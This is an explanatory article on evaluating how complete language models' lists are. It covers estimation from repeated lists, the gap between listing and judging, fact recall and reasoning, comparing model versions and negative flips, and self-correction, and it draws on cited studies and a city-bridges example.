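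A model can even give the same poor list every time. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) asked open models to list 1,183 sets with known members, such as the 88 official constellations. The sets had a median of 12 members, and the best model's F1 was only 36.88 out of 100. The models always chose the most likely next token, so asking again would usually have produced the same list. No item would then have appeared on just one list, and Chao2 would have estimated that nothing was missing.

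### Changing the prompt, the model or the source

A different prompt can bring up items that the first one didn't. It often helps to split the request into parts, such as railway bridges, footbridges and the bridges in each district. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues that a model without such a structure has no principled way to tell when a list is complete. But the parts must together cover everything, and no prompt will bring up a bridge the model doesn't know about.

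Other models, including other versions of the same one, can fill some of these gaps. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that switching systems changed the answers more than asking the same system again. The average similarity between lists was 0.69 within a system and 0.51 between systems, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top of the list.

For example, one question asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka. ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in all 200 of their answers. Perplexity named the same three sports in all 100 of its answers, and Kambala was not among them. Every answer gave three sports, as the question asked, so someone who used only Perplexity would have had no sign that Kambala was missing.

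The two-list estimate of 40 bridges is more informative if the lists of 30 and 24 come from two different models rather than one. It is probably still too low, because different models learn from much of the same text and will tend to miss the same obscure bridges.

Outside sources are the best check, and they don't have to be complete. Suppose someone walks through the city, crosses 20 bridges and finds 15 of them on the pooled list. The list's recall is then about 75%, if those bridges are typical of the city's. With only 20 bridges, the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%, and a longer walk would narrow that range. A Wikipedia page is a weaker check, because the model probably learned from it and is more likely to list the bridges the page mentions.

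Contributions from many people can also serve as the repeated samples. Luggen et al. (2019), in *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*, use volunteers' edits to estimate the completeness of lists in Wikidata, a public database. Unlike a model answering from memory, the volunteers can look things up.

### Asking the model how many items there are

Asking the model how many items belong on the list, or how complete its list is, would be much easier. But Li and colleagues avoided asking models how many theorems they know because earlier research had found such answers inconsistent or exaggerated.

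Some evidence suggests that models can learn when to stop. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on fictional people's diaries, which had one to eight entries each. They asked the models to recall all of a person's entries in order, and counted an answer as correct only if it included every entry without errors or additions. The smaller models often recalled a seemingly random number of entries, but with enough size and training data, the models usually recalled the right number. Diaries with more entries were no harder to recall.

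This was a favorable test because the entries were numbered and the training included the same question with correct answers for 90% of the people. The diaries also contained everything there was to know, so the models only had to recall what they had learned. A model that listed every bridge in its training data would pass an equivalent test about a city's bridges even if the city had 20 more.

Giving the right total and listing the right items also seem to be partly separate abilities. *Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting* (2026) tested 22 models on finding all the relevant moments in a long video and on counting them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.69. GPT-5 came first at listing and third at counting, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came first at counting and sixth at listing. The best scores were only 30% for listing and 24% for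 counting. These video results may not carry over to lists that a model recalls from memory.

A model's stated total is most useful when the user can look it up, as with the 88 constellations that the International Astronomical Union recognizes. Most lists have no official total, so the model's number also needs checking.

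## Telling missing knowledge from a failure to list

When a model leaves a bridge off its list, it may never have learned about the bridge, or it may have learned about it but failed to list it. The user needs to know which, because a better prompt can help only if the model has learned about the bridge.

### Asking about the omitted item

A tester with an answer key can name the missing bridge in a new conversation and ask whether it crosses the river within the city limits. If the model answers yes, it probably recognizes the bridge but failed to list it.

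However, some models say yes to almost any plausible name, so the tester should also ask about decoys, such as bridges over the canal. Suppose the model says yes to six of the eight river bridges that it left off its first list, and to two of eight decoys. These rates are 75% and 25%. If the model also says yes to a quarter of the river bridges that it doesn't recognize, the share that it does recognize is about two thirds:

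(0.75 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.67

A model that answers "no" may still have learned about the bridge, because a model can get one question about a fact wrong and another right.

### Listing and judging the same words

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen and colleagues compared listing with judging on a task that requires no memory. They showed models 15 English words and one of four rules: the word has a double letter, has at least eight letters, contains "th" or ends in "s". They asked the models either to list every word that fit the rule or to judge each word separately, answering yes or no. The rule settles every case, so the answer key is complete. The models worked without hidden reasoning and always chose the most likely next token.

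The table gives F1 scores over 240 sets of words. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that a model learns in training.

| Model | Listing | Judging | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.259 | 0.599 | 0.340 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.252 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.483 | 0.769 | 0.286 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.439 | 0.567 | 0.128 |
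| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.485 | 0.676 | 0.190 |

All ten open models given this test were better at judging than at listing, though the gap was only 0.044 for Mistral 7B. The largest Qwen2.5 model was barely better than the 14B model at either task.

These averages don't prove that a model recognized the particular words it left out, since many of its judgments were wrong. Spelling may also be an unusual case, because models read tokens rather than letters. A second test, with whole numbers and rules such as "is even" or "is prime", avoids both problems. Qwen2.5-72B had a judging F1 of 1.000 on the numbers but a listing F1 of 0.787. It could therefore correctly judge nearly every number it had wrongly left out or included.

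Chen and colleagues tried a task between listing words and answering separate questions, in which the model labeled all 15 words yes or no in a single reply. With both methods scored set by set, the 72B model got 0.714 this way, almost the same as its 0.718 from separate questions. It could handle 15 words at once when it had to label every one, so its difficulty with listing was apparently in choosing which words to write down and when to stop. The 14B model did worse with a single reply (0.590) than with separate questions (0.734), so it seems to have had trouble handling many words at once as well as choosing words and knowing when to stop.

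Asking for the list again improves recall, but not to the level reached by judging the words separately. Pooling 16 lists from the 72B model, generated at a higher temperature, raised recall from 0.544 for one list to 0.842, compared with about 0.98 for separate judgments. The pooled list also keeps every wrong word from all 16 attempts.

### Format, wording and training

To write a free list, a model has to copy words accurately and decide when it has finished. Chen and colleagues removed both demands by having the model fill in a form with "true" or "false" for every word:

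| Model | Free list | Form | Separate judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.207 | 0.300 | 0.599 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.343 | 0.364 | 0.657 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.396 | 0.528 | 0.761 |

The free-list scores are lower than in the main test, which used a different limit on answer length. The form helped all three models, but they still scored 0.23 to 0.30 lower than when they judged the words separately. Much of the smallest model's trouble was with copying, since 42% of the words in its free lists were not among the 15 it had seen, compared with 1% for the 14B model. Changing the order of the words made little difference.

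The researchers didn't try the form on the 72B model, but having it label every word in a single reply, which is nearly the same task, almost eliminated its gap. A user who already has candidates is therefore better off asking for a verdict on each one, even in a single request, than asking for a list of those that qualify.

The wording of the listing prompt also affects the score. Across four versions, the 14B model's F1 ranged from 0.460 to 0.572. Even the highest was well below the model's judging score of 0.761.

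Another possible explanation is that instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, rewards short answers and so may teach models to end their lists too early. Chen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after instruction tuning, with the same prompt, and found almost identical listing scores of 0.384 and 0.382. The untuned version wrote 8.5 words on average when only 4.9 were correct, so it was not stopping too soon. They tested only one model at one size, and other companies' tuning may have different effects.

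### Writing the rule as code

Chen and colleagues then asked the three smaller Qwen2.5 models for a short Python function that accepts the words that fit the rule and rejects the others. They ran each function on the same 15 words. The F1 scores were 0.999 for the 3B model, 0.978 for the 7B model and 0.999 for the 14B model. The 3B model could therefore express the rule almost perfectly in code, even though it scored only 0.259 when applying the rule to write a list.

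This result is narrow because the prompt stated the rule and the model only had to translate it into code. The program also needs candidates to check. If the user has a spreadsheet of the region's 200 bridges with columns for city and river, a model can write a program that picks out the right ones. Without the spreadsheet, the names have to come from the model's memory or from a search.

### How reasoning closes the gap

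Results from models without hidden reasoning may not carry over to the many current models that use it. Chen and colleagues tested two stronger models on the word lists, first with reasoning off and then, on 120 of the lists, with a low level of reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning | Listing | Judging | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Off | 0.673 | 0.932 | 0.259 |
| GPT-5.1 | On | 0.976 | 0.984 | 0.008 |
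| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 0.881 | 0.961 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 0.964 | 0.999 | 0.035 |

With reasoning on, GPT-5.1's gap was too small to distinguish from zero. At least on this task, then, the weakness is mainly in listing items in one pass.

Chen and colleagues propose that reasoning lets the model apply the rule to one word at a time. It can note that "kettle" has a double letter, that "planet" doesn't, and so on through all 15. The model already makes this kind of judgment well, and in its final list it only has to repeat the words that passed. This fits the finding that labeling every word also helped the 72B model. But checking one word at a time requires a set of candidates and a rule that settles each case.

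Neither was available for the synonym lists, the other kind of word list in the study. The models had to recall every word that can express a given meaning, and the answer key came from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. For "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies", the key has "archetype", "original" and "pilot". Qwen2.5-14B named the first two but not "pilot", and it added several words that aren't in the key, such as "prototype". No rule generates these three words, and a model that goes through candidates in its reasoning must think of "pilot" before it can judge it.

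Qwen2.5-72B named 58% of WordNet's synonyms. Its F1 was 0.786 for judging but only 0.191 for listing, though Chen and colleagues warn against relying on this gap because WordNet lacks some synonyms. They didn't test reasoning on the synonym lists, so it is unclear how much it would help there. Reasoning improved only one of the two models at writing tests for computer programs, another task without a ready-made rule.

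Most requests for complete lists, such as a list of a city's bridges, are more like the synonym task than the spelling task, so reasoning can close the gap only if it also helps with recall.

### Facts that a model has learned but can't recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested recall directly, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They separated facts a model had never learned (the empty shelves) from facts it had learned but couldn't produce when asked (the lost keys).

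The test for whether a model had learned a fact, or "encoded" it, had two versions. Both gave the model the original text up to the point where the answer appears. In one, the model continued the text, and in the other, it answered a question about what came next. The model did each version eight times, with reasoning off so that it couldn't work out the answer from other facts. The fact counted as encoded if more than half of the graded answers to either version were correct.

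Four questions tested recall without showing the model the passage. Two followed the order of the text (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). A model counted as knowing the fact only if it answered each of the four questions correctly more than half the time.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed the recall test on about a quarter to a third of all the facts. Smaller models more often lacked the facts. The share of facts not encoded fell from 85% for the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 23% for the largest, with 27 billion.

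The test for recall is stricter than the test for encoding, which makes recall look worse by comparison. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two prompts, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A model that gets three of the four right has clearly not lost the fact. The benchmark also covers only Wikipedia, so the 95–98% figure may not apply to a footbridge that appears only in local records.

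Even so, two findings suggest why lists have gaps. First, rare facts were much harder to recall than popular ones, even when the model had encoded them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts in the popular group but only 63.3% in the rare group. An obscure bridge may therefore be missing from a list even though the model has learned about it.

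The direction of the question also affected recall. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of encoded facts when the questions followed the order of the text and 74% when they reversed it. Reversed questions were no harder when the models chose from four possible answers, so the models could often recognize an answer they couldn't produce. Calderon and colleagues did not test requests for lists, but these may often work like reversed questions. An article about a bridge usually names the bridge first and then the river it crosses, whereas the user names the river and wants the bridges.

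### What thinking recovers

With reasoning turned on, models designed to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The difference would probably be smaller if reasoning mainly helped models guess or deduce the answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models recall what they have already learned.

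Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. It also reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2. But the strongest models still failed on 11–12% of all the facts.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps with simple facts that don't need to be worked out in steps. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On one set of 1,000 factual questions, this raised accuracy from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2%. The extra tokens seem to help by giving the model more computation before it answers, but very long filler helped less, and no filler worked as well as real reasoning.

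Most of the remaining benefit seems to come from related facts that the model recalls while reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues took a short list of these facts from the reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and gave the list to the model with reasoning off. The model regained most of the improvement. Similarly, recalling a city's districts or railway lines might help a model list a bridge it had missed. The method has a risk, because answers were more often wrong when the reasoning contained invented facts.

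Models also don't necessarily use their reasoning well to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models did better on factual questions when explicitly told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. Further training also improved their recall.

Calderon and colleagues compare these lost facts to words on the tip of a person's tongue. People in that state feel that they know the missing word, and a similar signal would help a model audit its own list. But there is little reason to assume that models have one. *Before the Word* (2026) studied small models that sometimes fail to produce a name but can still choose the matching description. It did not measure any feeling of knowing, and it warns against taking the comparison far.

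The closest evidence on recalling several items without a rule comes from *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree and tested whether models could give all the documented answers from memory. For example, some sources say Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910 and others say 27 August. The best model, Kimi K3, answered 52.4% of the questions completely and 45.3% incompletely. It gave a wrong answer or none of the documented ones to only 2.4%.

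Reasoning raised the share of complete answers by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 45%, but by less than 5 points for the larger Qwen3.5 models. The two smallest Qwen3.5 models did slightly worse with it. In two of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined, the model treated one account as the consensus in its reasoning and left out the other, although it had given both with reasoning off.

Pan and colleagues didn't ask the models directly about the accounts they left out, so an incomplete answer may reflect a fact that the model never learned, one it failed to recall, or one it recalled but left out. To separate missing knowledge from the other two cases, a tester could ask the model whether any source gives 27 August as Mother Teresa's birth date, and ask the same about a date that no source gives.

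## Comparing model versions on the same request

When a new version of a model comes out, a user can give it an old request and see whether the list gets longer. Suppose the request is for the bridges in a city, and the new list has six more correct bridges than the old one. The new version may have more information about the city, or it may just include more uncertain answers. The old version might also have done as well on a second attempt. To separate these explanations, a tester has to run each version several times and keep everything else the same.

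### Fixing the request and recording the version

The tester should send both versions the same prompt, in a new conversation each time, with the same temperature, reasoning level, length limit and tools. Matching search access is especially important, because a version that can look names up has an advantage unrelated to what it learned in training.

A product name isn't enough to identify a version. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They asked both versions to think step by step and say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version had stopped writing out the steps, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4. It called nearly every number composite, and since half of the numbers were composite, it was right about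 half the time.

Without the step-by-step instruction, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%, so most of the larger drop with the instruction came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to it. A new version that lists fewer bridges may likewise respond differently to the request without having lost any knowledge.

Providers don't always announce such changes. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) notes that OpenAI had updated the model behind "gpt-3.5-turbo" twice by November 2023 without making the updates visible to developers. Testers should request a dated version by its exact name if the provider offers one, and record the date of every run. They should also record which model answered, since it may not be the one they requested. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's programming interface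 has an option that automatically sends a request to another model if Fable 5 rejects it.

Comparing versions on a single prompt can also mislead, because an update may raise accuracy with one prompt and lower it with another. Ma and colleagues had two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from March and June 2023, label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. From the earlier version to the later one, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a plain instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt included two examples.

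*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) found the same problem when newer models graded how well passages answered search queries. The share of grades that matched the human grade fell from 55.8% with GPT-4o Mini to 35.6% with GPT-5 Mini on one prompt, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% on another. A prompt refined on the old version may suit that version better, so it is safer to write several wordings of the request in advance and use them all.

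### Relative recall from a pooled list

Suppose that version A lists 28 correct bridges in a large city and version B lists 34, and that 22 bridges are on both lists. There is no answer key, but the tester has looked up every name and removed the wrong ones. Together the lists contain 28 + 34 − 22 = 40 different bridges. The share of this pool that each version found is its relative recall:

| | Correct items | Found by this version only | Relative recall |
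|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 28 | 6 | 70% |
| Version B | 34 | 12 | 85% |

Relative recall is usually higher than true recall because the pool leaves out any bridge that both versions missed. If the city has 50 bridges, true recall is 56% for version A and 68% for version B. But the missing bridges inflate relative recall by the same factor for both versions, so the ratio between them is still right. Version B found 21% more correct bridges than version A, whatever the true total.

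The figures also depend on which lists are in the pool. If a third version added five new bridges, the pool would grow to 45, and the relative recall of A and B would fall to 62% and 76% even though their lists hadn't changed. Relative recall figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same pool.

The tester should also record the wrong names. If version A gave 2 wrong names and version B gave 10, precision would be 0.93 for A and 0.77 for B. F1 against the pool would be 0.80 for A and 0.81 for B, so B's advantage would almost disappear.

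### Testing whether the difference is chance

The 22 bridges on both lists don't help to show which version is better, so the tester can set them aside. This leaves 18 bridges that only one version found, 6 for version A and 12 for version B. If the versions were equally good, each of these bridges would be equally likely to be on either list, like the result of a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6, in either direction, is:

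p = 2 × (number of ways to get 6 or fewer heads in 18 tosses) / 2¹⁸ = 2 × 31,180 / 262,144 ≈ 0.24

A difference this large would therefore occur by chance about a quarter of the time. With 18 bridges, p falls below 0.05 only if the split is at least 14 to 4. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two sets of paired results.

The test assumes that the 18 results are independent, but items on a list are not. If version B started on railway bridges and named eight in a row, those eight came from one choice, but the test counts them as eight separate successes. A single decision to extend the list can also add several items. The true p-value is therefore probably higher than 0.24, and a result that looks significant on this test may not be.

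Repeated runs largely avoid this problem, because the tester can treat each run as one result however its items are related. Suppose the tester runs each version five times, in separate conversations, and counts the correct bridges:

| | Correct items in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 25, 27, 28, 30, 31 | 28.2 |
| Version B | 28, 32, 33, 34, 36 | 32.6 |

There are 252 ways to divide these ten results into two groups of five. In 12 of them, the averages differ by at least as much as they do here, so p = 12/252, or about 0.048. This is moderate evidence that version B finds more bridges. If the tester had run each version only once, they might have gotten 31 from version A and 28 from version B and concluded the opposite.

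The result applies only to this request. The tester would need many requests to find out whether version B is generally better at listing. They should average each version's runs on each request before comparing the versions across requests.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, used a similar method to test five version changes. Each changed how severely the models graded by more than random relabeling of the versions could plausibly explain. The direction of change varied, even within one family of models. The study's measure of scoring agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and then fell with 4.6, so the effect of one update is a poor guide to the effect of the next.

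### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. In the bridge example, the six bridges that only version A found are negative flips. Version B's list is better, but a user who replaces version A's list with it will lose six correct bridges. Merging the lists and checking the names that appear on only one would be better.

Average accuracy can hide negative flips because the change in accuracy is the share of cases that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91% between Llama 1 and Llama 2, but 10.27% of questions were negative flips, so about 10.44% must have flipped the other way. The researchers trained a small add-on for each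 version before testing it, and some of the flips may come from that training.

Studies report negative flips as a share of either all cases or only the cases that the old version got right. The six lost bridges are 15% of the pool of 40 but 21% of version A's 28 correct items. The choice matters most when the old version got few cases right. From Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 32.38% to 69.76%, and negative flips were only 2.47% of all questions but 7.6% of those Phi 1 had answered correctly. For the Llama update, negative flips were 14.1% of the questions that the old version had answered correctly.

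Flips are harder to define for open-ended answers, because a score can fall slightly without the answer being wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues also compared summaries of conversations, scoring each by how much its wording overlapped with a reference summary. After the Llama update, 49% of the summaries scored lower, although the average rose slightly. Even a tiny decrease counted, so this figure is a poor measure of how many summaries got noticeably worse. For lists, counting the items lost is more informative than counting the lists whose recall fell.

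In the toxicity study by Ma and colleagues, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong after an update. In one of the two datasets, toxic discussions were 42.5% of the total but accounted for 90% of these right-to-wrong changes. Someone comparing lists of bridges could similarly sort the lost items by type or district, since a new model version may have lost most of the footbridges while gaining in every other group.

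Recent models have the same problem. Yu and colleagues found that, with the simpler prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had higher agreement with human graders than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on both of their datasets, but it wrongly graded 5.7% of the cases that the older model had graded correctly.

### How many flips are noise

If a model names a certain bridge in half of its runs, the bridge will often appear in the answer before an update and be missing afterward, even if the update changed nothing. Some apparent negative flips are therefore just differences between runs.

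In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tried to separate real changes from random variation by asking small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Cacioli called a change in a question's share of correct answers reliable if it was more than 1.96 times its estimated standard error in either direction. Llama 3.1 was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than Llama 3 overall. After excluding questions that both versions always got right or both always got wrong, 952 remained. Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 321 of these and reliably worse on 270.

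The test for a reliable change was fairly loose. For the Llama models, it counted a change of two correct answers in ten as reliable, which happens often by chance if a model gets a question right about half the time. Cacioli therefore also shuffled the version labels, and 95% of the shuffles produced no more than 229 changes in either direction. The Llama models had more than 229 gains and more than 229 losses. The update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 had 254 losses, but shuffling could produce up to 299, so chance could explain them.

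The gains and losses also differed by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, psychology and economics, while Qwen 3 got worse at law and better at physics, psychology and economics. A lawyer who switched to Qwen 3 because of its higher average might have gotten worse answers to legal questions.

Cacioli also compared the Llama results with a single run of each version in which the model always chose the most likely next token. The single run missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it found were not reliable. One run is therefore a poor way to find which items an update gained or lost, even when it gives a good estimate of the average.

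Yu and colleagues repeated their Gemini Flash tests three times, and the share of grades that matched the human grade had a standard deviation of less than 0.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that the changes they found in the averages weren't noise, but weaker evidence about individual grades that flipped, because a model can make different mistakes in each run and still make the same number of them.

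But noise can't explain all negative flips. Ma and colleagues ran the same inputs 20 times, and 63.8% of the losses were on inputs where the model gave the same answer every time.

### What the prompt leaves unstated

A request for a list of bridges leaves open which bridges count, and it rarely specifies whether to include names the model is unsure of. Each version fills these gaps with defaults, which can change from one version to the next.

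*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters on explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The researchers drew up 20 plausible requirements for each task, such as warning travelers about the weather. Each prompt stated only ten of them, so the researchers could measure how often a model met the same requirement with and without being asked.

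Performance got worse in 22.9% of cases, where a case is one requirement under one prompt and one update. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left out, and performance on 5.9% of those requirements fell by more than 20%. The figure for large drops is more informative than the 22.9%, because the tests used at most 200 examples per task and a small drop could be chance. When the prompt didn't ask for answers that were easy to skim, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to give them after a minor update, from the May to the August 2024 version.

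Yang and colleagues didn't test requests for complete lists, but the lesson probably applies to them too. If the prompt doesn't specify whether to include doubtful names, one version may list 40 bridges and another only 25, leaving out the doubtful ones, although both can recall the same 40. The prompt should therefore request every item, define what counts, and ask the model to include uncertain names and mark them. It shouldn't contain a long list of instructions, because Yang and colleagues found that models met fewer of the stated requirements as the number increased, with drops of up to 19%.

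### Predicting which answers an update will lose

It would be useful to know which answers a new version is likely to get wrong without checking them all. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether a model's internal numbers can predict negative flips, where the old version was right and the new one is wrong. They studied five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They also studied one update with a much larger jump in ability.

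The table shows some of the flip rates they found. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, and GSM8K and MATH are sets of mathematics problems.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Old correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 29.1% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 24.7% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH | +1.8 | 55.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | GSM8K | +35.6 | 4.9% |
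| Qwen2.5 to 3 | GSM8K | +3.1 | 2.6% |

The change in accuracy is a poor guide to the number of flips. The two Gemma results come from the same update, but the flip rate was five times as high on MMLU-Pro as on GSM8K. Part of the reason may be that the models answered the MMLU-Pro questions without working through them and were often wrong. Some of the old version's correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which a new version can lose without getting worse. Each version also answered each question only once, so some of these flips may be the unreliable kind that Cacioli found.

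The simplest signal for predicting flips was the new model's confidence, the probability it gave to its own answer. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by how often it ranked a random negative flip as riskier than a random answer that hadn't flipped, so guessing would score 0.5. Confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro questions that the old version had answered correctly. Users without an answer key can't identify those questions, and across all questions the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

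Measures of how much the two versions' probabilities differed often improved the predictions for programming and harder mathematics. But no signal was best for every task and update, and combining several rarely helped.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old version. This clearly helped in only one of three examples, where the score on a set of 164 programming problems rose by 1.8 points, or about three problems. In the other two, the old version's mistakes canceled out its correct answers. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so the method might do worse on a new update.

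These signals require access to the model's probabilities or internal states, so they are of little use to someone who sees only the text of a list. But the user can often easily keep the old list, see exactly which names the new version dropped, and look those up.

### One request to two Claude models

On 9 June 2026, Willison asked two of Anthropic's models to list all of his open source projects, most recent first, with a rough release date for each. Both received the same prompt, including a misspelling of his name, and neither could search the web. Willison published the full replies under his username, simonw (2026). Claude Fable 5 gave 15 entries. Claude Opus 4.8 gave four, all also in Fable's list: LLM, Datasette, sqlite-utils and Django.

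Both models described their lists as incomplete and recommended checking Willison's GitHub profile. Fable mentioned that he has published hundreds of repositories. Opus wrote that it was limiting its list to avoid giving wrong dates or inventing entries.

Counting the entries in each list would miss some projects. Several of Fable's entries cover more than one project, such as "ttok and strip-tags". Opus's answer mentions shot-scraper, which has no entry, in a sentence after the list. A tester would have to decide beforehand whether to count projects mentioned outside the list.

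The example also shows why the coin-toss test can mislead. Eleven entries appeared only in Fable's list and none only in Opus's, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. But if that one Opus reply was more cautious, that alone could explain all eleven missing entries. Relative recall is no more useful here, because Fable's list contains the whole pool and would score 100%, even though its reply acknowledged that the list left out a large number of projects.

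Willison ran each model once, and the two belong to different tiers, with Fable costing twice as much as Opus. He suspects that Fable is larger and knows more, though Anthropic hasn't disclosed either model's size. The comparison therefore shows only that Fable offered more than Opus in one reply. It can't establish a trend across versions or show how much of the difference came from knowledge and how much from caution.

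A better test would run each model ten times with the original prompt and ten times with an added instruction to include doubtful projects and mark them. The results could be checked against Willison's records. If the added instruction brought Opus close to Fable's number of correct projects, most of the original difference probably came from Opus leaving out doubtful projects.

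## Testing whether a model finds errors in its own answer

A user who has only one answer can ask the model that wrote it to look for mistakes. Researchers have mostly tested this on questions with a single right answer, such as mathematics problems, because they can easily tell whether the review helped. The results apply mainly to finding wrong entries in a list, since finding missing entries needs separate tests.

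### Detection, location and correction

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) splits self-correction into detection (recognizing that an answer contains an error), location (finding the step where the first error occurs), and correction (producing the right answer). A model can do one without the others. It may notice that a total looks too large but not find the wrong step, or it may solve the problem again correctly without noticing that its first answer was wrong.

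Suppose a tester has 100 answers, each of which adds up the lengths of a city's bridges in several steps. Seventy of the totals are right and 30 are wrong. The tester has the model review every answer, without revealing which are wrong, and counts the results:

| What the tester counts | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: wrong answers that the model flags | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| False alarms: right answers that the model flags | 7 of 70 | 10% |
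| Location: flagged errors for which it names the first wrong step | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| Correction: wrong answers that become right | 9 of 30 | 30% |
| Spoiled answers: right answers that become wrong | 5 of 70 | 7% |

Net detection, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, is 0.50. If the tester divides by all 30 wrong answers, the location rate drops to 40%, the share in which the model identified the faulty step.

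Studies often leave out the last row of the table. A tester who reviewed only the wrong answers would report nine corrections, but the review also spoiled five right answers, so the number of right answers rose only from 70 to 74. In general:

change in accuracy = share wrong × correction rate − share right × spoiling rate

The net gain in accuracy here is 0.30 × 0.30 − 0.70 × 0.071, or 0.04. This result depends heavily on how many answers were right before the review. If 95 of the 100 had been right, a review with the same two rates would have corrected one or two wrong answers and made about seven right answers wrong. When a model reviews a list, the equivalent mistake is withdrawing a correct item.

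### From judging answers to correcting them

Two studies from 2022 gave some reason to expect that models could check their own work. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models answer questions and then judge whether each answer was true. They used the probability that the model gave to "true" as its estimate of the chance that the answer was right. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall.

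However, the models judged smaller models' answers more easily than their own. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may seem to it borderline between right and wrong, or that it may be overconfident about them. When the answers were short, the model judged better if it was shown five of its answers to the same question before being asked about one of them.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models on separate tasks, including judging whether a summary had a flaw, describing the flaw and rewriting the summary. Larger models were better at criticizing their own summaries and could use the criticism to improve them. But the researchers concluded that even large models may be able to detect flaws that they don't describe.

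The models in this study also had to criticize every summary, even a perfect one. Saunders and colleagues suggest using the separate yes-or-no judgment to decide whether to request a criticism. Asking "What did you miss?" similarly assumes that something is missing.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that models often support a wrong answer with claims that they can recognize as false. The researchers tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified that answer. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 and 745 as its factors, but when asked separately, it recognized that 13 is not a factor.

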